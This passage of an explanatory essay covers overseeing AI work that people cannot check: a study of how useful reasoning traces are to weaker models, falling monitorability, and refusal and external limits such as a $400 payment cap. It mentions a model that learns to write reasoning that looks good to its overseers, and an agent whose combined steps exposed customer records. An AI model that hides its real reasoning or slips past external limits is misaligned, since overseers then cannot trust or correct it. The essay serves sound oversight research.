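Roytburg and colleagues measured this with 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two much weaker models longer and longer opening portions of each trace, and had them finish the problem each time. A trace scored higher the more often the weaker models reached the right answer, averaged over all the portions.

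More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for usefulness. The claim in the paper's abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest is therefore too strong.

Useful reasoning traces were often long. Those from Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and one other model in the top five averaged between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens (short pieces of text), or very roughly 3,000 words per problem. Rewarding a model for shorter traces would save reading time, but the model might then write down only what it cannot work out internally and leave out steps a checker needs.

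A reasoning trace's usefulness for finishing a problem also differs from its usefulness for catching errors. In mathematics and logic, the first helped predict whether a weak model could verify the trace, but the connection was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers. They also left out closed models such as GPT-5, because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders who read these summaries face the same question as a user of *OrchVis*, and they cannot read the original reasoning.

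Readable reasoning can also become a less reliable safeguard from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by watching a model, had decreased with GPT-6 Astra. Overseers who rely on reading a model's reasoning therefore need to test this method again for each new model. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good is a risky fix, because the model may learn to write what the reader wants to see.

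### Refusing work that nobody can check

An overseer can also refuse to use work that nobody can check, but this rules out correct work along with the errors, as when a debate judge rejects every argument that might be obfuscated. If OpenAI had published only the main results that had a formal version, it would have held back about 58 per cent of them, and many of those may be right.

Refusing work that is too hard to check sometimes only causes a delay. A mathematician can wait for a formal proof, and an engineer can send back a huge code change and ask for ten small ones, each with its own tests. But a company that insists on readable work may have to use a less accurate model, and it may fall behind competitors who accept work they cannot follow. An overseer who knows this has a reason to call something checkable when it is not.

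Refusal can be limited to some of an agent's actions. Foster suggests that agents should prefer reversible actions and should need a stronger justification for irreversible ones. A company might accept an agent's unexplained changes to a draft but not to its only copy of the customer database. Foster also recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, in a mechanism small enough for people to verify. If a payment system refuses any charge above $400, nobody has to understand the agent's travel plan to know that it cannot spend more than that on a ticket. Such limits cover only the harms that somebody has thought of, so they can miss a combination of steps like the one that exposed the customer records on the test server.

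These compromises offer less protection when developers are deciding whether to deploy a more capable AI. They may be unable to reverse the consequences, and external limits work only if the AI cannot get around them. If nobody can check the safety assessment, refusing to rely on it means not deploying the AI. The developers would then also lose the help they wanted from it in assessing its successor.
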